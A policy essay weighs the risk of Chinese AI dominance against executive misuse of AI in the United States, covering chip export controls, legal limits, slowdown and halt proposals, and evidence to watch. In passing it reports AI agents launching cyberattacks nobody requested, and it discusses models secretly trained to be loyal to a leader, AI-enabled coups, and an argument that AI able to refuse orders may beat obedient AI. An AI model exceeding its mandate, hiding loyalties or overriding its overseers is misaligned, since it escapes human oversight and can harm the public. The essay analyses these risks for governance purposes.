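The argument about checks mostly applies before anyone has unchecked power, and the argument about the leader's character mostly applies afterwards. Which argument matters more therefore depends largely on how long the earlier period lasts.

Checks on executive power take different amounts of time. South Korea's lawmakers voted down martial law in under three hours. A federal judge took 27 days to block Trump's measures against Anthropic. Americans won't choose another president until November 2028. All of these checks could work if AI took ten years to go from useful to overwhelming, but if it took two weeks, only the legislature would have a chance, and it might not recognise the danger in time.

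An invented example shows how much this matters. Score lasting tyranny over the world at 100, whichever country it comes from, and score a dominant country that still has working checks at 10. If *s* is the chance that the United States keeps its checks and *r* is the chance that China develops comparable ones, then

extra harm of Chinese control = 90 × (*s* − *r*)

With slow progress, *s* might be 70% and *r* 5%, which makes Chinese control worse by 58.5 points. With very fast progress, *s* might be 10%, which shrinks the difference to 4.5 points. Someone can therefore think that China's government is far worse than America's today and still be nearly indifferent about which one gets overwhelming AI next month.

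Davidson's estimates suggest that *s* could be fairly high, though they don't measure it directly. On Cognitive Revolution, he guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was 10%, and that the chance of a coup would be perhaps 2% if AI played no role. The 10% includes futures in which no American leader ever controls overwhelming AI, so the chance of losing the checks must be higher in the futures where one does.

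The comparison also depends on how long a ruler's power could last. Xi is 73 and Trump is 80, so age would normally remove both within a couple of decades. If their power ended with their lives, China might get another chance to reform, as it did after Mao, and Americans might get their elections back. AI could prevent this by greatly extending a ruler's life or by enforcing his orders after his death. The more permanent his control would be, the more important the few months or years before he becomes impossible to remove. Wagner's best point in favor of the United States is that it might get a couple of chances to change direction in that time, while China might get none.

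### The view from a third country

Americans have a simple reason to prefer American control, because they would keep their vote if the checks on their government survived. But about four in five people in the world are neither American nor Chinese, and those checks would protect them only indirectly, through whatever sympathy American voters and judges had for foreigners.

The government of a dominant but still democratic America could exploit foreigners without losing an election, so suppose that in the invented example this outcome scores 10 for an American and 40 for someone in a third country. With slow progress, Chinese control would then be worse by 58.5 points for the American and 39 points for the foreigner.

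The foreigner's score depends a lot on where he lives. Someone in Taiwan has an obvious reason to fear Beijing more, while someone in Cuba or Venezuela might fear Washington more. People in countries allied with America used to have good reason to expect decent treatment, but one commenter said this was no longer obvious, though it had been a year earlier.

Several commenters thought a dominant America would still care more about outsiders than a dominant China would. JenniferRM argued that people in almost every nation have relatives in the United States who feel warmly about the old country, whereas China is overwhelmingly Han Chinese and its government favours that group. The United States also grants citizenship to hundreds of thousands of immigrants every year, while China grants it to almost none. These are decent reasons to think an American government would be less likely to treat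 the rest of humanity as worthless.

But caring about how other people live can also be a reason to interfere. Another commenter said that America considers its values universal truths, while China might be content to let foreigners live in ways it considers inferior as long as they posed no threat. On this view, the American government would be kinder but also more likely to try to run the world.

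Davidson described how it might do so. A United States that was far ahead could install friendly rulers through AI-enabled coups, sell India AI systems that were secretly loyal to American interests, or take other countries by force. He didn't say how likely these possibilities were. He also described a less dominant America that leaves other countries alone while Xi uses AI to make his rule in China permanent.

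Many people outside both countries would reasonably prefer that neither one dominates. Grunewald pointed out that the choice is usually between China reaching AGI three to six months after America and reaching it six to twelve months after, and rarely between an American and a Chinese AGI. The shorter gap helps a country that wants to bargain with both, although it might also encourage America and China to take more risks.

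### If nobody controls the AI

All of this assumes that humans control the AI. If they might lose control, the difference between the two governments matters only in the futures where they keep it. If the chance of losing control is 50% in both countries, the 58.5-point difference falls to about 29 points. If the chance is 90%, it falls to about 6.

But the chance may differ between the two countries. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, another LessWrong discussion, is about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. One participant attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover, and three-fifths to a worse future without a takeover. A Chinese win would probably mean a close race, however, so some of the added takeover risk might come from the closeness of the race rather than from China.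 Another participant had noticed the same people emphasising takeover in one conversation and Chinese values in the next.

Wagner thought China was less likely to build AI that stayed under control, because far fewer people there worked on the problem. Porter replied with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI and identified 11 key research groups. The field was still small, but China was clearly not ignoring the problem.

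China's politics could make it either more careful with AI or less careful. Autocrats fear rivals, so they might restrict an AI that could become one. The person who started the existential-risk discussion also doubted that America would be the country to shut down a profitable project. But a government that punishes bad news may learn about problems too late, because officials can't safely report them.

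Even if America would build powerful AI more safely than China, that might not justify racing. One commenter imagined a 15% chance of catastrophe if America built the AI and 22% if China did. If racing raised the American figure above 22%, an American victory would carry a higher risk of catastrophe than a Chinese victory without a race.

Humans losing control of AI might not be the worst outcome. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that future AI systems could live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, although heavier training on economic tasks could make later ones less so. If future systems do meet those standards better, making AI perfectly obedient to Xi or to an American president could be worse than leaving it able to refuse.

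## Export controls, slower development and legal limits on the state

Supplying the government with AI probably lowers the risk of Chinese dominance but raises the risk of misuse at home. Some other policies lower one risk and barely affect the other, and at least one could raise both if a president abused it.

### Chip sales to China

The United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, has changed repeatedly over the past year:

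- December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
- January 2026: The Commerce Department began to review applications case by case.
- July: More Chinese buyers had licences, but deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported.
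- August: Beijing let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.
- November: Nvidia stopped shipping. It had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

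A rule that took effect on 19 November also makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries, which used to be legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a datacentre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each.

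Datacentres already above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in America. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected datacentres, which would be useful for running models but much less useful for training a large one.

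The case for strict export controls rests mostly on projections of how much compute each country would add. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, cites figures for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. America would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large-scale chip sales.

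Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that America should sell chips to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first and can buy more of them than anyone else. He also says restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

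Alexander thinks China will develop its own chips whatever America sells it, and will use both Chinese and American chips. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports him. It rationed H200s after Washington had licensed them, which it would have had little reason to do if it were content to depend on Nvidia. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. That may be true, but it is a better argument against the original controls than for selling chips now.

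Some critics of the export controls have no commercial interest in selling chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. If an AI lead confers less power than that, the controls are less useful, though they would still slow China down.

### Does controlling chips empower the president?

Export controls mainly restrict foreign buyers and the companies that supply them. Of the policies that hold China back, they probably come closest to lowering the risk of Chinese AI dominance without raising the risk of misuse by an elected government.

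But export controls do give the president some leverage over Nvidia. When Huang briefly lost his job in November, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A company that needs the executive's permission to sell in China has good reason to keep the president happy, though none of this proves that anyone struck a corrupt bargain.

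The president's leverage comes from deciding each case separately. A flat ban would slow China more and leave the president with less to bargain with, so case-by-case licensing is worse than a ban for both risks. Congress could also take back some of the president's discretion. The pending OVERWATCH bill, which Amodei endorsed in June, would as introduced let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

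Congress has at least begun to ask questions. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said a main question was why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he refuses to appear on 17 December.

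The controls have one other drawback at home. If they work, the Chinese models that an American opposition party can download will be further behind the models the president uses.

### Legal limits on the state

The most direct way to reduce executive misuse is to restrict what the government may do with AI. In June 2026, Amodei suggested four limits:

1. Fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority.
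2. Neither soldiers nor police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
3. Agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk for domestic surveillance and law enforcement.
4. Anyone facing government action, such as a regulatory case, would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used in that case.

The limit on buying data has the longest history in Congress. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to ban government purchases of data that would otherwise require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Amodei presented all four limits only as ideas to consider. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on model testing and a policy framework on job losses along with the essay, and promised substantial funding for both, but it made no such promise for the limits on the state.

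Three of the legal limits would do little to weaken defence against China. A ban on domestic use wouldn't affect a war abroad, though it would need an exception for foreign attackers in case Chinese drones struck an American base. Without bulk data, agencies would lose a quick way to look for unknown spies, but they could still get a warrant for someone they already suspected. Equal access to AI in legal cases wouldn't force the government to share its secret models, because it could use a weaker one for the case.

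The accountability rule for weapons, which gives a judge an off switch, is a harder case. China could try to hack the switch, and a judge might use it at a dangerous moment. Judge Katsas has a similar worry, that constrained models could fail in the middle of an operation. Limiting the judge's power to operations inside the United States or against Americans would help. The rule is still worth some loss of military effectiveness because an army of obedient drones would be very useful in a self-coup.

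The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of how much protection against China is worth giving up for legal limits. Supplying the government removed 3 points of expected harm from China and added 2 points at home. If legal limits halved the added harm to 1 point, they would be worth having as long as they reduced the 3-point gain against China by less than 1 point. But a president who is ready to ignore the courts may ignore these laws too, so the limits would work best if developers also built them into the systems.

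### What safety rules cost

People who want to beat China often oppose safety rules for AI companies because they fear the rules will slow America down. Alexander tried to estimate the slowdown from bills such as California's SB 53, which make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic dangers.

He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% rise in costs would reduce that ratio to about 9.8 (10 ÷ 1.02).

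Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, a 2% loss is log(1.02) ÷ log(10), or 0.86%, of that lead, which is between three and six days.

Even if his estimate were much too low, the conclusion about priorities would hold. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would together multiply costs by about 2.6, cutting a tenfold advantage to just under fourfold. Large-scale chip sales would still do more damage, cutting that advantage to about twofold.

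Some safety rules might also help against China. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tags that track chips would make smuggling harder. Neither measure gives a president much power over Americans. Requiring companies to publish how their models should behave may also make it a little harder to hide that a model was trained to serve the president, although a dishonest company could train its model to behave differently from what it published.

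### Slowing down while holding China back

Alexander's estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown, which Amodei began to call for in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Also, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

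Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei said this could allow more time for safety work without giving up America's lead.

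Amodei still wanted to hold China back. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed instead that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of this wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

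These waits could delay American companies far more than the rules Alexander considered. If only American companies waited, and each wait delayed them by the full 90 days, two generations of models would put them about six months behind schedule. China's public models are probably three to eight months behind. The actual delay should be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models. But the plan depends heavily on export controls, since a country needs a lead before it can give up part of it for safety.

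China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

This is logically consistent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties in the 1970s while Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But those treaties left each side able to destroy the other. Amodei's offer to China is much worse, because China would have to slow down while in second place and stay there.

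Smaller agreements are easier to reach. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote. The hotline wouldn't require either country to give up any AI, and it would give the president no new power at home. If runaway agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating this as an act of war, provided Beijing believed the caller.

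A slowdown would probably reduce the risk of misuse at home too, by giving courts and legislatures more time to react. But this works only if the limits also cover models built for the government. If they slowed public models but not classified ones, the executive would gain the exclusive access that Forethought warned about.

### An international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

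The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 has about the same processing performance as an H200, so this limit is nearly 50 times as strict as the threshold in America's new rule on remote access.

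Limits on computing alone would not be enough. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and escape monitoring. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. It would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

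A halt would address the worst form of rival dominance by preventing either country from building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that it would also give up the American lead, and that a government could abuse the power to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

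This is a good answer if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, Americans would be accepting monitoring now to guard against a distant danger. A halt also leaves existing models in use, and a government can already use these to search records for its opponents. The most interesting safeguard is shared control, since a president couldn't easily redirect inspectors who also answered to Beijing, but few Americans would want to rely on the Chinese Communist Party to protect their civil liberties.

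The proposal is also far from being adopted. Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Power to block a model

Even a modest slowdown needs someone to enforce it. Karpf questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and the obvious alternative is the government. So far Washington has relied mostly on promises. In September AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

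The Accord gives the president little legal power over these companies, though they may hesitate to break a promise made to him. Amodei wants binding law, and in June he proposed letting the government block the release of a model that outside tests had found too dangerous. By November he also wanted it to be able to stop a training run inside a company, which Parekh calls close to "a license to train". OpenAI's rival proposal specifies no role for the government, which avoids giving the president this power but leaves nobody to enforce the limits.

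The dispute with the Pentagon shows how a president could abuse a blocking power. Suppose the government had held that power in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Instead of calling the company a supply chain risk, officials could have said that its next model was dangerously good at hacking, which was true of Mythos Preview, and delayed it indefinitely. They could also have approved a similar model from a company that had accepted "all lawful uses".

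Anthropic would have found a block by a safety agency much harder to fight. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company was a saboteur, but a safety agency would nearly always have a plausible reason to block a frontier model, because these models are dangerous.

Winning in court might also come too late. Lin's final judgment came six months after Trump's ban, which is longer than Mythos Preview's lead over its closest American competitor. A company blocked for that long could lose its lead even if it won its case. The country might lose the use of its best model, and other developers would learn not to refuse the president, so this kind of abuse could raise the risks of both Chinese dominance and government misuse.

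Amodei recognised the danger in June, when he wanted to limit the blocking power to hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three, with protection against political favouritism. In November he asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. But Parekh's summary of the November plan includes testing for "national security risks", a much vaguer category. A narrow list would be safer, because Hegseth used national security powers against Anthropic.

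Letting private organisations do the testing might help, but they would still need the government's authorisation, and a president could threaten to withdraw it. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones. That would protect people if the federal government is too lenient with AI companies, but it would not protect a company that the federal government wants to punish.

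A deadline would be more useful. For example, a company could go ahead with a model unless the agency persuaded a judge within 30 days that it was too dangerous. This would make it harder to punish a company through delay, but the agency would sometimes fail to stop a dangerous model because it ran out of time to make its case.

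## Observations that would change either estimate

The right policy depends partly on how likely each danger is, and those estimates should change as evidence comes in. An observation is evidence of a danger if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the danger is real ÷ its probability if the danger isn't real

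The ratio is easiest to use with odds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance (another invented number) that a president will entrench himself, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see something three times as likely if he will entrench himself as if he won't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

An event with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the estimate, however dramatic it is, so an event that both sides expected should barely change anyone's estimate. Grayzel's *A Very Sound Midterm Forecast* reports that, months before the 2026 midterm elections, The Economist's model gave the Democrats a nine-in-ten chance of winning the House and the betting market Polymarket gave them 78%. Suppose a Democratic win was 85% likely if the president was going to entrench himself, because he might cheat, and 90% likely if he wasn't. The win then has a ratio of 0.94 and lowers a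 10% estimate of entrenchment to 9.5%. If his party had kept the House, the ratio would have been 1.5 and the estimate would have risen to about 14%.

The estimates after those two results, weighted by how likely each result is, average 10%, the same as the current estimate. Someone who expects their estimate to be higher next year should therefore raise it now.

Several reports of one event also count as only one observation. If three newspapers cover the same leaked memo, the second and third would probably have followed the first whether or not the danger was real. Someone who tripled the odds for each newspaper would raise a 10% estimate to 75% because of one memo.

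### What to watch in China

| Observation | Why it is diagnostic | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories mass-produce advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory | Chips are almost the only thing China lacks | Raises the chance of a Chinese lead a lot |
| A Chinese model is the first to gain a major capability | Distillation can't explain it, because there is no stronger model to copy | Raises the chance of a lasting lead |
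| China uses AI to force a concession from another state | It shows that better AI gives usable power | Raises the chance of coercion a lot, and of permanent domination somewhat |
| China leads for a year or more and coerces nobody | A lead should have produced some attempt if China wanted to use it and could | Lowers the chance that a lead becomes domination |

These observations concern different steps toward dominance. Chips and a first-place model would show that China can get ahead, but they would be weak evidence about whether it could then force other countries to give in. The two also overlap. If China could make all the chips it wanted, people would already expect it to produce a leading model, so the model's arrival would change their estimate less.

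A prototype chip is weak evidence, since a Chinese company would probably show one off whether or not it could mass-produce it. Large shipments to Chinese datacentres would be much stronger evidence. A record score on a public test is also weak evidence, because developers can train for the test. A cyberattack would count as coercion only if the victim gave something up, since states hacked each other long before they had AI.

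### What to watch in Washington

| Observation | Why it is diagnostic | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The president ignores a final court order | Courts depend on the executive to enforce their rulings | Raises it a lot; an appeal or a delay raises it much less |
| AI takes over jobs whose holders could refuse an order | Every past self-coup needed people to cooperate | Raises it a lot if the AI puts the president first; could lower it if the AI puts the law first |
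| The president removes inspectors | They find and report abuses | Raises it a little |
| Agencies use AI to watch political opponents | There are few innocent reasons to do it | Raises it a lot |
| The government interferes with an election | Elections are how voters remove a leader | Raises it a lot; accepting a defeat lowers it |

Two of these observations involve AI, but only the replacement of staff depends on it. The other four show whether a president wants to escape the checks on his power and whether anyone stops him, which would matter even without AI. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested also tracking how useful AI is for political manoeuvring and how loyal to one person a developer can make it.

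Some warning signs have already appeared. *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health* (Brechenmacher, 2026) reports that Trump fired 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside federal agencies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because presidents have ordinary reasons to want their own appointees. In 1981, Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired some of them.

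The most systematic list is the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, a set of questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether specific events will happen. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that by August, 11 of the index's 37 events for 2025–2026 had happened. These included a federal court holding part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling, and Justice Department leaders overriding normal procedures to pursue a prominent opponent or critic of the president.

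The total of 11 is less informative than the individual events. For example, one was "a senior military leader joining an election campaign", which happened when a former vice admiral ran for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Metaculus forecasters had given this a 7% chance, but it has almost nothing to do with whether a president will take over the country.

### Democracy ratings and their critics

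Researchers try to summarise events like these in one number by using expert ratings. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks experts on each country to score features such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials, typically with five or more experts per question. It combines the scores into indexes from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers both elections and the limits on elected governments.

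On that index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its largest one-year drop since 1789. V-Dem's 68% uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is much larger than the margin of error. Hungary took more than four years to fall as far under Viktor Orbán, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

Most of the damage was to Congress's ability to check the president. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The judges who ruled for Anthropic would fit that pattern. V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures still rely on the 2024 vote.

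Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, emails political science faculty at American universities, asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and averages the ratings. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 in July 2026, when 568 experts answered. They had recently given Mexico 60 and Canada 88. In July, 55% said the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% said it had unfair elections with weak checks.

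Critics object that both indexes measure the opinions of academics, who may share political leanings. Averaging their ratings removes one expert's quirks but not a bias that most of them share. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* makes this objection to Bright Line Watch, and notes that its rating fell from 60 to 56 after American forces captured Maduro. A raid in Venezuela has little to do with whether Americans can vote out their government, although the experts may have been reacting to a president who used force without asking Congress.

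Bias against Trump doesn't fully explain the experts' ratings. In July their average of 60 was slightly above Republican voters' 59 and well above Democrats' 50. A better criticism is that the experts' forecasts of bad events have tended to be too pessimistic, as Bright Line Watch's own records show.

Other ratings of American democracy also fell, but by much less than V-Dem's, which fell 24%. According to figures compiled by the Pew Research Center, Freedom House lowered its rating from 84 to 81 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, a fall of about 4%, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its rating from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, a fall of about 3%. The scales aren't equivalent, but a gap this large suggests that the size of the decline depends heavily on what each organisation chooses to measure.

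These ratings shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence, because they mostly judge the same events. The same goes for UCLA Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026), which reports a survey of federal judges, lawyers and law professors. Someone who became more worried when Trump fired the inspectors general shouldn't do so again when experts lower America's rating because of the firings.

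### The November 2026 midterms

*Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reports that the president's party lost both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. The Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their best result since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026).

The Republicans were expected to lose the House, so how the president and his party behaved is more informative. In September the political scientist Frances Lee predicted a normal midterm in which losers would mostly concede and new district maps would not save the Republicans, a view she called "falsifiable optimism". In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she concluded that she had been too cautious. For example, Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn their map to win 11 of 14 House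 seats, but Democrats looked likely to hold ten of them. Trump had said he would only accept "honest" results, but he accepted these and congratulated the Democrats.

If a president determined to entrench himself would accept such a defeat half the time, and any other president would accept it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for acceptance is 0.56. Seeing the president accept the defeat would then lower a 10% estimate to just under 6%, a much bigger change than the loss itself justified.

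But there are good reasons not to lower the estimate much further. A landslide is hard to steal, and Trump was not on the ballot, so he could accept the result without losing his job. Brechenmacher also attributes the defeat mainly to high prices and the war with Iran, and partly to anger about corruption, and thinks it would be risky to count on that combination again. A close presidential election would be a far better test.

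There were also some signs of interference before the vote. Issue One's *2026 election health check* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the last three members of the federal commission that certifies voting systems in July, and that the Justice Department later decided to send election monitors to six states. In October, Rakich (2026) found in *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* that specialists thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

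The midterms will probably strengthen the checks as well as test them. In its October survey report, Bright Line Watch expected Democratic gains to make Congress resist Trump more forcefully, and Congress is the check that V-Dem thought had weakened most. Metaculus' *2026 US Midterm Elections* gave a 50% chance that Congress would limit the president's war powers before January 2029 if the Democrats controlled it, and 5% if the Republicans did.

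### Forecasts and their record

In its July survey, Bright Line Watch asked experts about something close to entrenchment. On average, they gave an 8% chance that by 2032 leaders would face no real checks and Americans would be unable to vote them out, and a 27% chance of unfair elections with weak checks. Spread evenly over six years, an 8% risk is about 5.4% per four-year term, close to the invented 5% used earlier. However, the question didn't mention AI, and the experts answered before the midterms. They have also been too pessimistic in the past, which is another reason to think the true figure is lower.

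The experts expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins.

Forecasts of particular acts vary more. Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that in 2027–2028 the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. AI forecasting systems and the experts, after a correction for their pessimism, gave 11% to 24%. The groups agreed more closely on the chance of a new investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, giving 46% to 61%. If one began, the experts gave a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by 2030. An attempt and a success are therefore separate evidence, because a failed prosecution may show that a president wants to punish opponents while the courts still protect them.

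For the Chinese dominance estimate, scaling01's projections cover when Chinese models might catch up on benchmark scores, but not whether a lead would let China coerce anyone, which is the more disputed step.

AI systems may soon make forecasts like these much cheaper to produce. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says nobody yet knows how well the AI systems' skill carries over to conditional questions, which are about how one event would affect another.

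Deciding whether to supply the government requires forecasting each risk with and without supply. These conditional forecasts are easy to misread, because developers might be more willing to supply the government when China looks dangerous. Chinese dominance could then be more common in futures with more supply, even if supply made it less likely.

Forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress, but they erred in the opposite direction from the democracy experts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

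Past forecasting errors therefore suggest lowering estimates of attacks on democracy and expecting powerful AI sooner. The risk of an AI-enabled self-coup depends on both, so it is unclear whether to raise or lower that estimate. Faster AI progress probably brings both Chinese dominance and misuse by an elected government closer, but it doesn't show which risk is greater.

### Evidence that comes late or stays hidden

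The strongest evidence may come too late to use. Nobody can be sure that a robot army will obey an illegal order until a president gives one. Ordinary coups can also succeed before the public hears about them. Davidson told AXRP that plotters sometimes gather the top commanders and announce that everyone has agreed to a coup, and nobody objects. Similarly, if China used its AI to force a country to give in, that would show that a Chinese lead was dangerous, but only after China had gained that lead.

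Annual ratings are slow too. V-Dem's latest scores describe the end of 2025, so they miss everything that has happened since, including the midterms.

Governments and developers don't need strong evidence to adopt safeguards with small downsides. If a safeguard does 1 point of harm and would halve a 100-point harm, its expected benefit equals its downside when the danger is 2% likely (0.02 × 50 = 1). Training military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders might meet that threshold today. Refusing to supply the government at all has a much larger downside, because it could help China, so it needs more evidence.

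A president can ask for obedient AI openly, in which case the evidence would be public, though people would argue about what it meant. A company that trained a model to be secretly loyal would try to hide it. Davidson suggests that outsiders might discover the loyalty only five years later, when somebody invented a better test. They would also need a stored copy of the model to run the test on.

Much of the rest is classified, including which orders military AI would refuse and whose data intelligence agencies feed into it. Sania and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of surveillance systems has gaps because governments operate many of these systems covertly.

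Silence is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If secret abuse had a 20% chance of leaking within a year, and false reports never appeared, a year without reports would lower a 10% estimate that abuse was occurring only to about 8%. A president's firing of inspectors is a modest warning sign, and it also makes later silence less informative. If it left the chance of a leak at 5%, a year without reports would lower the same 10% estimate only to about 9.5%.

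China's progress is partly hidden too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a November Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese datacentres linked to Megaspeed, a company the United States has since blacklisted, had Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. Washington had not approved these chips for sale to China, so anyone who estimated China's compute from legal sales would have missed them. A Chinese lab could also keep its best model secret, so the first public sign of a Chinese lead might come months after the lead began.
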